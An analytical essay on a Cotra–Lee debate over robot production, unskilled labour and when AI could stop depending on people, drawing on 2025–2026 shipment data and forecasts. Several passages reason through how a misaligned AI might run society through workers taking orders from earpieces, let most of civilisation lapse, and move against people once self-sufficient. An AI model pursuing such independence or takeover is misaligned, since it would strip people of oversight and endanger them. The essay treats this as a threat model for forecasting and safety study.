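Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if robots had bodies as good as ours and production doubled every year. He agreed that costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off, but said reliability improves less predictably. He gave the example of Waymo, whose software had handled 99 per cent of situations correctly ten years earlier, though it was very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

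Lee also doubts that general-purpose robots will do most of the work. A simple machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do 90 per cent of a task if a person carries the parts to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job this way, hire someone for the rest and then expand. If machines did 99 per cent of the work and production grew a hundredfold, as many people would be working as before. Production would still depend on those people, so an AI could become enormously productive without getting any closer to self-sufficiency.

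Cotra expects the remaining tasks to be automated at around the same time. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write essays, answer questions and write code at around the same time, because developers trained them on a wide range of text. She thinks robots trained on a wide range of physical tasks could follow the same pattern. This is her deepest disagreement with Lee about robots. Lee's view implies that the last 1 per cent could take decades to automate, whereas Cotra's implies that it might be automated within a few years of the rest.

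### Unwritten knowledge and new technology

Lee, who worried about unwritten know-how in chip factories, wondered whether replacing the staff would bring much profit beyond the savings on wages, since machines probably do most of the routine work already and the remaining people are there to fix faults. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, Cotra argued, and if a shortage of skilled workers limits expansion, companies will pay to capture those workers' knowledge. Lee agreed that companies would try. Scarce knowledge may therefore protect people for a while, but it may also attract the investment that lets AI replace them.

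Toyota is trying to teach robots the skills of its car factory workers. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak* describes ELEY, a wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers. Workers wear devices shaped like its fingers and repeat a task until the robot can copy them. After 1,500 repetitions over two weeks, it could fold a T-shirt almost without error. Toyota hopes to preserve its veteran employees' skills this way and even have robots teach them to new staff. Diagnosing a fault in a lithography machine is a very different task from folding a shirt, though, and the same fault may not occur 1,500 times.

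An AI might also not need human-like robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. Nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch, though aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects. Engineers also have no way to make steel and plastic heal as a cut finger does.

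They disagree about how quickly something far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology, and counting robots cannot settle that question. An AI that took this route would also give people less warning, because they could not track its progress through factory output.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee broadly agrees. If the true figure is around 30 million, that is well under 1 per cent of humanity. The AI would have a reason to preserve more people than that, because the essential workers need farmers and doctors, and their employers need customers. How many more would depend on how long it expected to need the workers. An AI that expected to need chip engineers for fifty years would have to keep schools and universities going to train their successors, while one that expected to need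 them for only eight years could let the schools close.

Cotra and Lee discuss a scenario in which unskilled workers take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Cotra had in mind thousands of people filling gaps among millions of robots. Lee thinks the gaps are too many and too scattered for thousands of people to fill. But he agrees that an AI could run a whole society through such workers, if they put up with it, a decade or more before robots could do everything.

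Such an AI would have little reason to preserve the rest of civilisation, since robots and a small town could provide most of the food, shelter and medicine that a few thousand workers need. The workers would have little bargaining power, because the AI would already know how to do the job and could replace anyone who refused.

The number of essential people could therefore matter more than the date of full self-sufficiency. If that number fell from 30 million to 5,000 in 2035 and to zero in 2060, most people would lose the protection of being useful 25 years before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, work out how many people each stage needs and track the total over time.

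### Forecasts of robot production

Some forecasters expect an automated economy even sooner than Cotra does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents a scenario, published in 2025, in which a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The scenario was already faster than its authors typically expected. By the time it came out, one of them had moved his median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028.

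In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, progress is slower, and household robots don't reach the reliability and adoption that Waymo had in 2025 until sometime between 2028 and 2030. Human drivers still carried the great majority of taxi passengers in 2025, so robots at that stage would be useful but far from replacing human workers.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask how many robots could be manufactured if the software suddenly became good enough. They estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. Extending that trend would give about 75 million in 2031, but they distrust this extrapolation because it starts from so few robots and because most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

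In Denain and Rivière's forecast, the tightest limit on making humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current suppliers could make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if they sold to nobody else. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple hands, since a dexterous hand can need dozens of extra moving parts.

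Factories making 3 million robots a year would take ten years to build 30 million, even if none broke down. At 10 million a year, they would take three years. These estimates leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production after the first few years, and they assume that people of ordinary ability manage the expansion.

The expansion would itself need people. Denain and Rivière calculate that to make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 workers to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, as well as the people who make the parts. An AI that wanted to become independent quickly would therefore have a strong reason to keep industrial society working in the meantime.

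Other forecasts for 2030 are lower, probably because they do not assume a surge in demand. TechNode (2026) reports a projection of 500,000 humanoids that year, and Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's forecast that shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s.

### Whether the signs have appeared

Lee said he would change his mind if humanoid robots improved faster than he expected in number, ability, cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". Cotra suggested watching production and the quality of robot hands, along with general-purpose robot software and how much of the AI supply chain machines had taken over.

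Shipments of humanoid robots have risen quickly. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 followed in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Morgan Stanley began the year expecting China to ship 14,000 in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) website reported in June.

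Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year vary widely. TechNode's figure is about 19,100, while the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000, as 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid robot.

If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 54,000 robots. Production would then reach about 28 million in 2035 if it doubled every year, and would pass that level in 2031 if it doubled every six months. Yearly doubling is enough for Cotra's ten-year forecast if the robots are capable and each lasts a little over a year. On robot numbers alone, the 2026 evidence favours her forecast.

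More than 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half were for entertainment, research or collecting data, according to Counterpoint Research. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, or roughly 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, and IT之家 reports that factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept. The use of robots to greet visitors is little evidence that they could maintain a power station.

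Car makers' plans partly support Lee's view that specialised machines will do most of the work. Toyota may need 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial equipment and the company has not approved a budget, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). Toyota's factory in Woodstock, Ontario, has used seven humanoids since April, according to Világgazdaság's *400 ezer új kolléga érkezik a Toyotához, egyikük sem kér fizetést* (2026). Hyundai is more ambitious and could build up to 30,000 of its Atlas humanoids in 2028. Its workers have organised a strike against the robots. Cotra expects this kind of resistance to cause little delay within the AI industry itself.

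Robots also have better hands and lower prices. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, a company spun off from the robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and that its newest model can sense touch over its whole surface. Touch sensing answers part of Brooks's objection, but a robot also has to use that information to control its hand. PrimeBOT sells personal robots from about $3,000, and Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the company built its second 5,000 in two weeks.

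None of these figures measures how long a robot works before it needs repair, which was Lee's main reason for doubting that production trends would lead to self-sufficiency. A $3,000 robot would be strong evidence against his view if it lasted ten years in a mine.
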